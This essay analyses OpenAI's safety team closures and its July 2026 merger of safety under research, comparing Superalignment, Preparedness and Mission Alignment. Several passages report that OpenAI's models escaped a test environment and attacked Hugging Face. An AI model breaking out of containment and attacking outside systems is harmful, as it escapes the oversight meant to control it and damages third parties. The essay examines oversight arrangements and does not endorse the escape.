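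A team can also give its members a stronger voice, because its head speaks for all of them and usually has regular access to senior executives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, reports that two employees without that backing warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

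This is what the critics fear, but it doesn't show that their remedy works. OpenAI had a Preparedness team throughout that period, and executives can ignore a team just as they can ignore two employees.

Safety staff scattered across a company can leave one at a time and attract less outside attention than the closure of a team would. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". But Kokotajlo had left that April, while the Superalignment team still existed, so having a dedicated team had not been enough to keep everyone.

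Counts of the losses differ by source. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter post from July 2026, described the latest person to leave as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to go in two years. Gizmodo's list from the same month mixes resignations with team closures, although a company can replace someone who resigns and keep the team. Neither tally includes the teams OpenAI created over the same period, such as Mission Alignment. Still, three closures in 21 months are hard to put down to chance. Whether all three meant a loss of safety work depends on what each team did, which is disputed for Mission Alignment.

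### OpenAI's reply and the July 2026 merger

OpenAI responds that safety staff have more effect when they work closely with the people building the models. A separate team may not see a model until it is nearly finished. If the team then finds that the model readily helps people write malicious software, it can ask for a delay or for a filter that blocks some requests. A safety researcher who had worked with the training group from the start might have changed the training data months earlier, with much less work. Having a separate team can also encourage everyone else to treat safety as that team's job.

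In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised along these lines. Mark Chen, by then chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

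Chen gave staff a second reason in a memo that Gizmodo quoted. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo's generous reading was that the industry is young and the most useful place for a safety check keeps changing. Its harsher reading was that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products sooner, but it acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this. Faster releases would put pressure on safety staff under either reading.

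The new reporting line is the weak point in OpenAI's case. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* notes that Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain wants to hold a model back for a month and the researchers who trained it disagree, the dispute goes to Glaese and then to Chen, who are both also responsible for research. They may well decide for Jain, but neither is independent of the people who want to release the model. The July change may also have been smaller than it looked. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the earlier arrangement either didn't last or covered different people.

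OpenAI has also given two explanations for its reorganisations that summer. Greg Brockman, its president, spoke of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. But Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that the company had described cuts as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, after Altman told staff to drop "side quests". Both explanations could be true, but integration should leave about as many people working on safety as before, while streamlining may leave fewer.

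Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. His figure is a rough baseline, and it would be useful to compare it with a count made the same way in 2027. It isn't comparable to the 16 people in Fortune's report, because Kolter included people who build guardrails for current products or investigate misuse, while Fortune's figure covered only work on AGI.

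### What evidence would favour each side

Tracking what happened to safety staff's warnings would be more informative than counting the staff, because staff numbers wouldn't show whether anybody listened to them. Suppose that in the year before the merger safety staff raised 40 serious concerns about forthcoming models, and OpenAI changed the model or the launch in 10 cases. If they raised 40 the next year and 20 led to changes, integration would look like the better arrangement. If they raised only 12 and 10 led to changes, the success rate would rise from 25% to 83%, but perhaps only because people had stopped raising the difficult ones. A reviewer would need to read some of the concerns as well as count them, and to check whether they came earlier in a model's development, since that is the main advantage OpenAI claims for integration.

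The critics' case would be stronger if records showed that researchers from closed teams got less computing time afterwards, or that their new managers gave them product work. Rosie Campbell's account somewhat supports the critics, since she could not find a job at OpenAI that would let her continue her research after AGI Readiness closed. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done, which supports the company, but "some" could mean most of it or very little.

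In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. The incident is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI had lost a safety function. OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment about five months earlier, but nothing known about that team suggests it would have checked the security of a test environment. The reported break-up of Preparedness, the team for catastrophic risks, came after the attack and so cannot have caused it. If anything, people who favour dedicated teams need to explain why having Preparedness didn't prevent the escape.

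### Mission Alignment beside Superalignment and Preparedness

How much OpenAI lost by closing a team depends on the team's written mandate, resources, power over releases and published results. The table compares these for the three teams.

| | Superalignment | Preparedness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more capable than people, within four years | Test models for dangerous abilities against published thresholds | One sentence in Altman's note to staff |
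| Resources | A promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 | Its own head until summer 2026 | About seven employees and a leader who reported to Altman |
| Power over releases | None known | Supplied test results to the people who decided | None known |
| Published results | Research papers with experiments | A risk framework and results of tests on models | Probably one paper on international security, without experiments |

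OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, but this covered only what the company had secured by that date and was spread over four years. If OpenAI later had three times as much, the same promise would amount to less than 7% of the total. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that Leike had resigned and had complained that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". A dedicated team with a public promise behind it could therefore still run short, which can support either side. It suggests that a separate team protects resources less well than the critics' argument assumes, but also that OpenAI's promises about safety need some means of enforcement.

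The team did produce research. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which it published in December 2023, used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to label the answers to a set of language tasks, then trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. The small model stood in for a human supervisor, and GPT-4 for an AI that knows more than the human does. GPT-4 could have simply copied the mistakes, but with the best method it performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was much better than the small model but short of what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. When OpenAI dissolved the team, it moved the remaining members into its wider research efforts, Fortune (2024) reported that month. OpenAI therefore broke up an experimental programme that outsiders could identify, even if parts of it continued elsewhere.

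The **Preparedness** team had the mandate that outsiders could check most easily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Since a 2025 revision, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported a more cautious view, that to reach Critical a model might have to find a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

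Whoever is right, they could argue about this because OpenAI had written down its standard. Nobody could hold Mission Alignment to Altman's one-sentence request in the same way.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree more about how to describe the change to Preparedness than about what happened. The specialists in each kind of risk now report to Jain. Engadget accepted the company's denial, apologised for its original story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, but Constantin thought that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

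That could matter when risks combine. A model might do moderately well on tests of biological knowledge and hacking without worrying the specialists in either subject. Someone looking at both sets of results might ask whether it could break into a laboratory's ordering system and also identify what to order. Jain can still ask that question, but the head of safety has many other responsibilities, while Scandinaro's post covered only severe risks. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed a dedicated leader, but it would be too strong to say that it stopped the work.

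**Power over releases.** None of the three teams seems to have had a veto over releases. Under the framework, Preparedness sends its results to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Kolter's committee has the clearest power to stop a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-member panel can halt a new system it finds unsafe. OpenAI announced the committee less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment, and it was still in place after Mission Alignment closed.

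However, a committee can only act on what it knows. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board until November 2023, testified that its members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was explaining why the board had tried to remove Altman, so she had her own decision to defend. But whether or not she was right about him, part-time directors rely on employees to tell them when something is wrong. Mission Alignment could have helped if it had a way to reach the committee, but the only reporting line Altman announced for Achiam was to Altman himself.

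### What the closure removed

If Mission Alignment had no technical programme and no veto, closing it removed no safeguard from OpenAI's models. A safeguard here is anything that changes what a model does or whether OpenAI releases it, such as a training method, a test, a filter or a required launch approval. On those two assumptions, a model released in March 2026 went through the same checks as it would have in December 2025. The closure of Superalignment and the change to Preparedness look more serious by this measure, because both teams did technical work that bears on model safety.

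Both assumptions are probably true, since no experiments by the team are known and the one claim that Achiam could review products before release was unsourced. The team's size also makes a large technical role unlikely. Seven people would be less than 4% of the roughly 200 Kolter counted, although a few well-placed people can have a large effect.

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument leaves out the safeguards that someone without a laboratory or a veto can persuade others to create. If Achiam had convinced the head of research to test every new model for its effect on lonely users, the test would belong to a research team and would have survived the closure, but OpenAI would have lost the person likely to ask for the next safeguard. Comparing the checks in place before and after February 2026 wouldn't reveal that loss, and its effects might take years to appear.

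So OpenAI more plausibly lost an internal advocate for the mission, whose value depended on whether anyone listened. Achiam was willing to object to the company's conduct, as he did over the subpoenas, but his presence in the job did not prevent that conduct. Integration is a less convincing answer here than it is for technical safety, because OpenAI can give a product group a pass-fail test for malicious software but not for whether a decision serves all of humanity.

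The date of this loss is also uncertain. Achiam stayed at OpenAI until the summer and said that he still joined internal discussions as chief futurist, but OpenAI hasn't said whom he reported to in that role. If he kept his direct access to Altman, the company had much the same advocate until July and lost him because he resigned. If he lost that access in February, the team's closure did more damage.

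Other missing facts could overturn the argument. If any of the team's unnamed members trained or tested models, the assumption about technical work is wrong. A list of the people whose approval a launch needed in 2025 would settle whether the team had a veto. The best evidence that the team had some influence as an advocate would be a decision that Altman or a product manager changed because the team objected, and one well-documented case would be enough. A record of objections that changed nothing would suggest that OpenAI gave up very little when it closed the team, though it would also reflect poorly on the company.
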